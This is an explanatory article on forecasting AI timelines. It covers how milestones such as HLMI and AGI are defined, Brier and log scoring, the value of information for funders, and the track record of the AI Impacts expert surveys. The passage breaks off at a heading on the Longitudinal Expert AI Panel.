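# Which forecasting methods and capability measurements reduce uncertainty about AI timelines, and how to fund them

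## What an AI timeline forecast says and how it is scored

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect on the world. Academic researchers, forecasting platforms, AI companies and small research groups publish these forecasts, and governments, charitable funders and AI developers use them to judge how urgently they need to prepare. Forecasters predict different milestones. Some predict when machines will first be able to do any task better than a person, and others predict when AI will do nearly all the work of building better AI. Economists usually predict when a change will be visible in productivity or employment figures. As of late 2026, the published dates range from 2027 to well past the middle of the century.

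### The date as a probability distribution

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the dates when a milestone might arrive. For each future year, it gives the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. The median is the date at which that chance reaches 50%. To show the spread, forecasters usually report the years at which the chance reaches 25% and 75%, or 10% and 90%.

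Forecasts with the same median can differ greatly. For example, two hypothetical forecasters, Anna and Boris, make forecasts at the end of 2026, and both have a median of the end of 2040. Anna thinks the milestone has about a 4.8% chance of arriving in each year if it has not arrived already. Her probability that it arrives within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/14), which reaches one half after 14 years. Boris is certain that it will arrive between the end of 2035 and the end of 2045, and he thinks it is equally likely to arrive at any time in that period.

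| Chance of arrival by the end of | Anna | Boris |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 18% | 0% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2045 | 61% | 100% |
| 2068 | 88% | 100% |

Somebody planning for 2030 should care which of them is right, but their medians are the same and so don't help. Anna's curve also has a feature that often confuses readers of real forecasts. Her most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, because the milestone can arrive in a later year only if it hasn't already arrived. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, described the course of events its authors thought most likely (their mode), and that their medians were later.

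### What the forecasts date

The most quoted target comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs and averaged the curves. The survey's headline year is the year when the averaged curve reaches a 50% probability of HLMI.

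Another group in the same survey forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Their forecasts for FAOL were decades later than those for HLMI, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. The gap is puzzling because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time.

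Other forecasters have defined HLMI differently. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a call for entries to a yearly forecasting survey, defines it as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which excludes plumbing and most of surgery. An older academic survey defined it as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is an even looser term, so a question about it needs a test that can settle the answer. The forecasting platform Metaculus asks when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. According to a copy of the question and its criteria on the prediction market Manifold, a single software system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which it converses through text, images and audio with judges who are trying to identify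 the machine. It must also show expertise across many fields and be able to assemble a model car. A system that could do all the world's office work but couldn't guide a pair of robot hands would therefore fail.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper than people. The question resolves when more than half the panel agree that a system meets the AGI definition.

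Some forecasters care most about the automation of AI research, because AI that improves AI could bring every later milestone forward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes this target as systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the best human team in the world with no AI. This definition captures what matters, but no company will run that experiment, so an outsider would have to infer the answer.

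### Capability, deployment and social transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts often treat as one. First, a system with the capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Second, people build it into widely used products and into their work. Third, its effects become measurable in productivity, employment or national security.

Different wordings of a forecast question can give different correct answers about the same system. Suppose a laboratory has a system that can do everything a tax inspector does, more accurately and for less money, but the law allows only a human official to issue an assessment. The system meets the HLMI question's standard for this one job. That standard may have been met before the system was built, because the survey's questions about single tasks defined a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced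 laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's wording, the system counts only if the laboratory offers it for sale, even if no tax office has bought it. The Metaculus wording requires someone to announce it. An economist looking at the employment of tax inspectors would find no change.

The length of time between the stages is disputed. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, however, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may not disagree, because they are forecasting different stages.

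Some evidence suggests that people disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about the effects that would have. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of the AI company Anthropic. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. Over half the staff expected AI to be capable of at least 80% of their current work by then, against 5% of American workers. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This is Anthropic's research on its own employees, who have unusual jobs and a stake in the answer, so it is only weak evidence about where people disagree.

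### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 20% of the events they rate at 20% happen, and likewise for every other probability. Checking this takes many forecasts. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because someone who gives every event the long-run average probability can be perfectly calibrated without adding any information beyond that average.

The Brier score, one rule for scoring forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a company will release a new model before March, and it does, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it does not, the score is 0.2² = 0.04. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability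 they believe. If the true chance is 20%, a forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.16, while a forecast of 5% has an expected score of about 0.18.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. In the same example it is ln 0.2, about −1.61, and scores nearer zero are better. The two rules differ most for extreme probabilities. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get similar Brier scores (0.98 and 0.998), but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecast of zero gets minus infinity. The choice of rule therefore matters for AI timelines, because much of the debate is about small chances of early arrival.

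Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous open questions in mathematics, by December 2027. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. He already calls his estimate "woefully off". If the solution holds up, his Brier score on that question will be 0.86 and his log score −2.66. But events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 7% chance still happen about 7% of the time, so one bad score is not enough to tell whether a forecaster judged poorly or was unlucky.

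The arrival of HLMI is one event, and it may be decades away. In the earlier example, Anna gave an 82% chance that the milestone would not arrive by the end of 2030, and Boris gave 100%. If it has not arrived by then, an observer who began by thinking them equally credible should favour Boris by only about 55 to 45, after four years of waiting. If it has arrived, Boris's forecast is refuted, but Anna had given it an 18% chance, and nobody can rerun history to check whether 18% was right. Asking the question again for 2031 and 2032 produces more forecasts, but they are all about the same event.

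Researchers can instead score the same forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, but so far the results do little to show whose timelines are more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared participants who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the year's questions.

### Benchmarks and trends

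Most attempts to do better start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They let researchers compare AI systems with one another and over time. According to Todd, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. A benchmark saturates when top scores get close to the maximum, and it can then no longer be used to distinguish the best systems. To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster plots a measurement against time, fits a curve (often one with a constant doubling time), and extends it to find the date when it crosses the level that stands for the milestone.

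Each step involves a judgement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, measured as the speed-up minus one. As an invented example, suppose engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months. They will work five times as fast in eighteen months. If the milestone requires a factor of seventeen instead of five, it comes a year later. It can also be unclear which past trend to extrapolate. Early in 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends, and ended up with forecasts that were too low.

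Errors in a growth rate also compound. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly gains in hardware (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times), and round the product down to tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power. Over a decade, that compounds to a factor of ten billion. If the true rate were fivefold, the factor would be about a thousand times smaller. They conclude that with growth of this kind, a mean or median prediction may be of little use to decision-makers.

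### The dates in late 2026

In the autumn 2023 round of the large survey of AI researchers, respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, polled in April and May 2026, gave a median of 2050 for AGI, and its superforecasters gave 2047, both conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. In early December 2026, the Metaculus forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* was 15 April 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

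Differing targets and the age of the researcher survey explain only part of this range. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires less skill, although the system must be on sale. Its median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if that happens, a 25% chance of it by 2039, or roughly a 20% chance overall by 2039. Lifland and colleagues therefore give about even odds of reaching a harder target more than a decade earlier. The median expert's conditional forecast is also wide, with its middle half running from 2039 to 2065.

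New evidence can move such dates quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, put a 50% chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, largely because of AI. Within days the whole group had moved to 2027, and they named the METR report as their biggest single reason. Such a measurement matters a great deal in the model they were already using, but forecasters who start from other assumptions might hardly move. A funder with limited money and little time therefore needs to know which evidence would narrow the spread even among people who disagree about how AI develops, and which of that evidence to pay for.

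## When information about timelines is worth paying for

Funders pay for research on AI timelines because they want less uncertainty about dates. A narrower probability distribution is useful only if the narrowing comes from evidence, so that the forecast stays calibrated and its expected score improves. Forecasters can also narrow their distributions just by becoming more confident, so a narrower distribution alone doesn't show that the research succeeded. How much research can usefully reduce uncertainty depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

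### Four sources of uncertainty

Part of the spread in published dates comes from unclear targets. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues say that different framings of a single definition can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. Question writers can remove much of this uncertainty cheaply by choosing one definition and a test for whether it has been met, but some will remain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, argue in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology that people won't necessarily know whether someone has built AGI even after the fact, partly because the concept is so imprecise.

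Capability measurements also have errors. In 2025 Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and submitted it to LM Arena, a public leaderboard. That version differed substantially from the model Meta released. Outside evaluators often get much lower scores than developers report. Funding can help fairly directly by paying for independent evaluators, private test questions and better human baselines.

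Even if we could measure today's systems perfectly, we still wouldn't know how their capabilities relate to the milestone. Sarma and colleagues note that a system better than people in 80% of domains might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. They also find no model with validated parameters that connects technical capability to effects on society. Research can clarify these links, but slowly, because testing a link requires cases where both the capability and the outcome have been observed, and nobody has yet seen AGI arrive. More data may not settle every dispute if researchers disagree about what would count as evidence.

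Finally, some uncertainty comes from events nobody can foresee, such as a credit crisis, a sudden ban or an unexpected new way of building AI. Research can't reduce this uncertainty much, so a forecaster can only allow for such events in the distribution.

The source of error that is easiest to reduce may contribute little to the total. Suppose a forecast of a date has independent errors from the instrument, the link and unforeseen events, with standard deviations (typical sizes) of 1, 8 and 5 years. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is about 9.5 years. A perfect instrument would reduce that to 9.4 years, while halving the error in the link would reduce it to 6.5.

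### How a narrower forecast can be worse

Boris, one of the two hypothetical forecasters, has a much narrower distribution than Anna and gives no chance of arrival by the end of 2030. If he has no good evidence for this, a planner who trusts him will neglect preparations that Anna's 18% might have justified. Real forecasters have also made their distributions too narrow. Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and on tests such as MATH the true scores landed in the far right tail of the predicted distributions.

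Good evidence can also leave a forecaster less certain. Suppose a forecaster gives early arrival a 10% chance, and then a study that is right 80% of the time points to early arrival. By Bayes' rule the chance rises to about 31%, which leaves the forecaster better informed but less certain. A study reduces uncertainty on average across its possible results, but a particular result can increase it. A funder who judges projects by whether the published range narrowed would therefore sometimes penalize good work.

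### A worked example

Suppose a funder has to choose between two plans. Plan A spends the whole budget within two years on preparing for advanced AI, and plan B spends it over fifteen years on building a research field. The funder thinks there is a 0.4 chance that AGI arrives early. The payoffs are in arbitrary units of benefit.

| | Early arrival (0.4) | Late arrival (0.6) | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
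| Plan A | 100 | 20 | 52 |
| Plan B | 30 | 80 | 60 |

Write p(s) for the probability of state s (early or late), u(a, s) for the payoff of plan a in that state, y for a signal, such as the result of a study, and p(s | y) for the probability of the state once the funder has seen the signal. The expected values are then:

- No information: V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s). The funder picks the plan that is best on average.
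- Perfect information: V₁ = Σₛ p(s) maxₐ u(a, s). The funder learns the state and then picks the best plan for it.
- A noisy signal: V(y) = Σ_y P(y) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | y) u(a, s). The funder picks the best plan for each possible signal, and the result is an average over the signals.

Without information, the funder chooses plan B and expects 60. With perfect information, the funder chooses A when arrival is early and B when it is late, which gives 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 80 = 88. Perfect information is therefore worth 28 to this funder, and no study of arrival dates can be worth more.

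Suppose a study has the same probability q of being right whichever outcome is true. A funder who follows it expects 0.4 × (100q + 30(1 − q)) + 0.6 × (80q + 20(1 − q)), which simplifies to 24 + 64q. The gain over plan B is 64q − 36, so a study with 60% accuracy adds 2.4 and one with 80% accuracy adds 15.2. If accuracy is below 56.25%, the study adds nothing because the funder does better to stay with plan B.

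*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that the value of information, V(y) − V₀, is never negative because a decision-maker can always ignore the signal. But this assumes that people use the signal well. A funder who follows a study with 55% accuracy has an expected value of 59.2, slightly less than with no study.

The cut-off exists because plan A is better only if the chance of early arrival is above 6/13, or about 46%. A study with 55% accuracy that points to early arrival raises the funder's estimate from 40% to about 45%, which is not enough to change the plan. De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that, in general, information has positive value exactly when it might move the decision-maker to a belief at which a plan that was best before is no longer best.

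The same study can therefore be worth very different amounts to people with the same choices and different starting beliefs:

| Accuracy of the study | Value if the starting chance is 10% | Value at 40% | Value at 46% (a tie) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 0 | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 0 | 15.2 | 19.4 |
| 100% | 7 | 28 | 32.3 |

A study is worth nothing to somebody who starts at 10% unless it is right more than 88% of the time. The 80% study may interest them and change their estimate a good deal, but they will still choose plan B.

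The value of a timelines study depends on payoffs as well as beliefs, so people who agree about dates can still disagree about whether to pay for one. Many people argue that being caught unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. If plan B has a payoff of −200 when arrival is early, plan A is the better choice whenever the chance of early arrival is above 17%. The funder who puts that chance at 40% should then choose A immediately, and the 80% study is worth only 4.8. Sarma and colleagues also give the opposing argument, that the harms of excessive caution, such as research nobody does, are real but diffuse and so easy to underweight.

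A signal that arrives after the funder has committed the money adds nothing, however accurate it is. If the funder can postpone the choice, the 80% study is worth waiting for only if the loss from delay is less than 15.2. Timing matters even more in the original example, because all of the gain comes from switching to plan A when arrival is early, which is also when there is the least time for a study. A study that would finish in time only when arrival is late is worthless, since the funder was going to choose plan B anyway.

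### Why a little information can be worth nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2001) set out the conditions in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. There are finitely many states of the world and possible signals, and the probability of each signal in each state changes smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. When the signal carries no information, the decision-maker has a best choice that is the same for every signal, and this choice changes continuously as information is added. Under these conditions, if some larger amount of information is useful, the value of information must have increasing returns over part of the range.

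The example meets these conditions if we measure the amount of information by how far the study's accuracy exceeds 50%. Plan B is strictly better before the study, so it remains the best choice when the study is only slightly informative. The study's value is zero up to 56.25% accuracy, and each percentage point above that adds 0.64.

This affects how much information to buy. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy above 50% costs 0.5 units. Perfect information then costs 25 and is worth 28, so the funder should buy all of it. At 0.6 units per point it costs 30, and the funder should buy none. A small purchase is not the best choice at any price in between. In real research, each further point of accuracy costs more than the last, so the jump would rarely be this extreme. Still, the example suggests that funding several studies can waste money if even their combined results are too weak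 to change a decision. A funder dividing a budget has to consider this when setting grant sizes.

The result does not always hold. At a 46% chance, the plans are tied, so even a slightly informative study has value because it breaks the tie. Decisions that can change gradually are an intermediate case. For example, a forecaster scored by the Brier rule can move a probability by any amount. If this forecaster starts at 40%, a signal with 55% accuracy improves the expected score by about 0.0023, and one with 60% accuracy improves it by about 0.0092. The marginal value of accuracy is still zero at 50%, but any signal more accurate than that has some value.

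Rare but decisive evidence is another exception. In the original example, suppose an investigation has a 10% chance of finding conclusive proof if AGI will arrive early, and never gives a false alarm. It will usually find nothing, and the funder will stay with plan B. But it has a 4% chance overall of finding proof, and switching to plan A is then worth 70 units, so the investigation is worth 2.8 units. This is more than the study with 60% accuracy is worth, and the value rises in direct proportion to the chance of finding proof.

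There is more than one way to measure an amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far the decision-maker's beliefs can be expected to move. By this measure, the first small amount of information has positive marginal value if the decision-maker gets the most useful signal of that amount, but almost always has none if they get the least useful one. Funders choose what to measure, so Radner and Stiglitz's result is mainly a reason not to buy evidence without a decision in mind, and a weaker argument against small projects that look for decisive evidence.

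### The case for adapting to events

Some people object that planners should adapt to AI as it develops and give up trying to predict it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and in their later newsletter. The argument can be reconstructed as follows:

1. A well-grounded probability needs either a set of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker.
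2. AI risk has neither, so estimates of it are personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude.
3. The consequences of policies are just as uncertain, sometimes even in direction, and people value the outcomes differently.
4. Benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, which leaves many opportunities to respond after a capability exists.
5. Some policies help, or at least do no harm, whatever happens.
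6. Planners should therefore put their effort into those policies and into the ability to absorb shocks.

The claim that there are no grounds for a probability is strongest for the chance of a catastrophe and weaker for technical progress, as Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept. They write that technical capabilities are more predictable than social effects, and that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts of the technology itself were "eerily accurate", while his forecasts of its social impact were mostly wrong about the direction. Planners can also manage without a precise probability. In the worked example, people who say 1% and people who say 40% should both choose plan B.

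The claim that some policies help in any case is stronger. Suppose we add to the example a plan C that yields 65 whether arrival is early or late, which beats both other plans at a 40% chance. Perfect information is then worth 23 instead of 28, the study with 80% accuracy is worth 10.2 instead of 15.2, and the study with 60% accuracy is worth nothing. A plan that does well in both cases therefore makes forecasts less valuable and weak forecasts useless. Strong forecasts remain useful unless that plan does nearly as well in each case as the plan made for that case.

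Climate researchers have had a similar argument. Dessai, Hulme and colleagues (2009), in *Do we need better predictions to adapt to a changing climate?*, argue that society can and must adapt effectively without accurate and precise predictions, and they question large investments in climate modelling that are justified by the claim that adaptation needs them. Freeman, Groom and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Better Predictions, Better Allocations*, argue that assessing the uncertainties more precisely would lead to more appropriate adaptation. Both can be right, because good predictions can be useful without being necessary, so a funder still has to compare the improvement with the cost.

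Sarma and colleagues reply that an adaptive plan depends on leading indicators. Anyone who plans to adapt must know what to watch, how to distinguish real progress from flaws in a benchmark, and when to reconsider the plan. For example, they suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research.

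This reply is a good defence of measurement, and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree with it. They list early warning systems among the policies that would help in any future, and they plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, into one. They say its purpose is awareness of the present, and that much of the effort people put into prediction will be misdirected without better measurement of the present.

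However, adapting often requires some prediction. Sarma and colleagues note that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. If a government needs four years to build such a system, it needs an indicator that changes four years before the layoffs, and choosing one requires forecasting what that change will lead to. This justifies funding forecasts over the few years that a particular response takes, but it gives little reason to pay for a more precise estimate of whether HLMI will arrive in 2047 or 2055.

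The record of warning signs is also discouraging. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, but, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They therefore advise using indicators for regular reassessment rather than as "trip wires" for automatic responses. This is sensible because the right threshold is hard to specify in advance. But an indicator that never changes anyone's decision has no value in the sense defined above. Before paying for one, a funder should be able to name a person or institution that would act differently if the indicator changed.

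Short timelines weaken the reply further. If AGI arrives in the late 2020s, Sarma and colleagues expect most of the research they recommend to come too late to be useful, and they doubt that planners would have time to observe and then update. They therefore call for faster monitoring and for preparations that begin before the evidence arrives. A funder who takes early arrival seriously should prefer measurements that produce results within months, even if slower ones would be more accurate.

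### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can affect the date it is about, but the calculations so far assume that it doesn't. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry used this observation as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies came to believe that they would fall behind if they didn't match that rate. Moore called his observation "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

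Publishing a forecast that AI will arrive early could bring the date forward by attracting money and talent, or delay it by prompting regulation. Sarma and colleagues describe both possibilities but do not estimate the size of either effect, so it is unclear which is stronger.

Forecasts can change the outcomes they predict, which makes a forecaster's record harder to interpret. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030, governments slow development in response, and it doesn't arrive by then. The forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.81, even though it may have been correct when it was made and may have done a lot of good. A forecast could also score well because it encouraged a race that brought AGI sooner.

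Information can also do harm once other people see it. It is guaranteed not to have negative value only for a single decision-maker facing fixed probabilities. If publication leads companies to race, and the race raises the chance of early arrival from 0.4 to 0.5, the expected value for a funder already committed to plan B falls from 60 to 55.

Forecasters can deal with part of the problem by making conditional forecasts, such as the chance of AGI by 2030 with and without a particular law. These are also more useful to a government, which can learn little from an unconditional 20% chance about whether the law would help. They are harder to score, because only one of the two conditions will come about. Comparing the two forecasts can also mislead. A government might pass the law only after seeing unusually fast progress, and AGI would then be more likely in the cases with the law even if the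 law slowed development.

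## Surveys and panels of AI experts

One way to forecast AI progress is to ask the researchers who build AI systems, because they know the technology well. The best-known attempts are three surveys that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also questioned a standing panel of experts roughly every month. These projects give a good picture of what experts believe, but it is much less clear that those beliefs accurately predict when AI milestones will arrive.

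### How the AI Impacts surveys work

The surveys go to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The 2016 and 2022 surveys used NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and the 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal. In 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed about 18,500 working addresses, offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and the 2022 survey had 738.

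Non-response looks like a minor problem compared with the ones below. A low response rate could distort the results if people with strong views about advanced AI were keener to reply, so the invitations described the topic only vaguely. Just 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Highly cited authors and industry researchers were less likely to respond, but most such characteristics had no significant association with the forecasts. One exception is that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

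Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions. Half of the respondents give the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within certain periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI). The published forecast is an average of the curves fitted to each person's answers, so it reflects both individual uncertainty and disagreement between people. A large sample estimates this average quite precisely, even if the respondents disagree widely.

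| Year at which the averaged chance reaches the stated level | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% year for HLMI barely moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey had a larger sample, but respondents from the two original conferences gave almost the same HLMI date as the others, so the change reflects a real shift in opinion. The 10% year moved by only two years, so anyone planning for an early arrival learned much less from the new survey than the 13-year change suggests.

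Forecasts for narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, also changed much less. Forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, and 11 moved later. Of the 18 that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had moved later. Researchers thus brought forward their forecasts for machines doing every task far more than their forecasts for most of the particular tasks they considered. This is hard to explain if they base their HLMI dates on detailed views about what AI can't yet do.

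### What the wording effects imply

In the 2023 survey, respondents who gave years put the 50% point for HLMI in 2040, 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it in 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. Asking for probabilities instead of years therefore moved the forecast by 17 years, more than the published date changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

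The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is even larger. Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the two groups should have held similar views. If the two milestones would arrive at about the same time, at least one of the two forecast dates must be off by at least 34 years.

The questions did differ in some ways that might matter. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who forecast full automation first had to date the automation of four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their answers later. (The most popular category for the last occupation was computing and mathematics.)

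Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* suggests that many respondents made up an opinion on the spot. A specialist in computer vision may never have thought about when machines will do everything, and small changes in wording can easily sway someone without a settled view. Only a small share of respondents had thought a great deal about the question, which is consistent with this explanation.

Another survey result gives some support to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance while they had worked in it, then extrapolated from that rate of progress. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. The calculation assumes constant progress, though most respondents thought progress had sped up. The check is also rough because nobody knows how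 many areas must reach human level before machines can do every task.

### The record on narrow milestones

Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet, but some of the forecasts about narrower milestones can now be checked. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged which of the survey's 32 tasks AI had achieved after five and a half years. He counted 10, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19.

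To interpret this score, he changed the forecasts and scored them again. When he multiplied or divided the expected time to every milestone by 1.5, the score was about 0.26 or 0.27. When he randomly swapped the forecasts between milestones, it was 0.31. This suggests that the experts were roughly right about the overall pace and had some idea of which tasks would come first.

The experts scored only slightly better than someone who knew just that AI would achieve 10 of the 32 tasks and gave each one a 31% chance, which would have scored 0.215. Nobody knew that total in 2016, so the experts deserve credit for coming close to it, but their knowledge of the individual tasks added little. The tasks are also not 32 independent tests, because one advance in language models can achieve several at once.

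Levermore lists other weaknesses. The survey asked when a leading laboratory *could* do a task within a year, but he could check only what laboratories had publicly done. His judgements were partly subjective, and his 90% confidence interval for the true count was 7 to 15. He also rounded most probabilities down to the nearest one the experts had stated, which probably made their score somewhat worse. He found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over five years also forecast well over several decades.

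Alexander graded the same survey with a different method and at first reached a similar verdict, calling the overall result "just right". He compared the experts' median date for each milestone with the date it was achieved. Six milestones came earlier than the experts expected and six came later. Only one forecast failed badly. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, but it had not.

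Alexander then looked at the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions with mostly new respondents, and found that its forecasts had done very badly. Nine milestones came earlier than the experts' median dates and none came later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. ChatGPT achieved five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed, though the experts had expected these to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, a standard Alexander judged it had already reached in 2019.

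Researchers are unlikely to have become much worse at forecasting in six years. Alexander's explanation is that both groups gave waiting times that sounded reasonable for a task's difficulty. An answer of about five years for a moderately hard task was roughly right in 2016, because AI then took about that long, but it was far too long in 2022, when the task was months away. This makes the good score for 2016 weaker evidence of skill than it first appears.

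### Does human-level AI always seem a generation away?

The science writer Charles Platt observed that people tend to predict transformative AI is about thirty years away, whenever they make the prediction. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a similar idea in *How We're Predicting AI*, using 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that the most common predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

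These predictions of human-level AI can't support a strong conclusion. They came mainly from people who had chosen to make a public statement about AI, and someone who expects nothing interesting for a century has less reason to publish a date. The predictors also meant different things by "human-level AI", and there were few of them in any one period. A survey that contacts everyone who published at a conference avoids much of the self-selection.

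The AI Impacts surveys only partly fit the pattern. The 50% date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016, about 37 years away in 2022, and 24 years away in 2023. A constant waiting time would have moved the date from 2061 to about 2067 by 2022, but the date barely changed. The narrow milestones fall in between, as Alexander found that the median milestone moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. A few moved sharply earlier, such as matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, which went from 2051 to 2027. Experts respond to evidence, but probably too slowly when progress speeds up.

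### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

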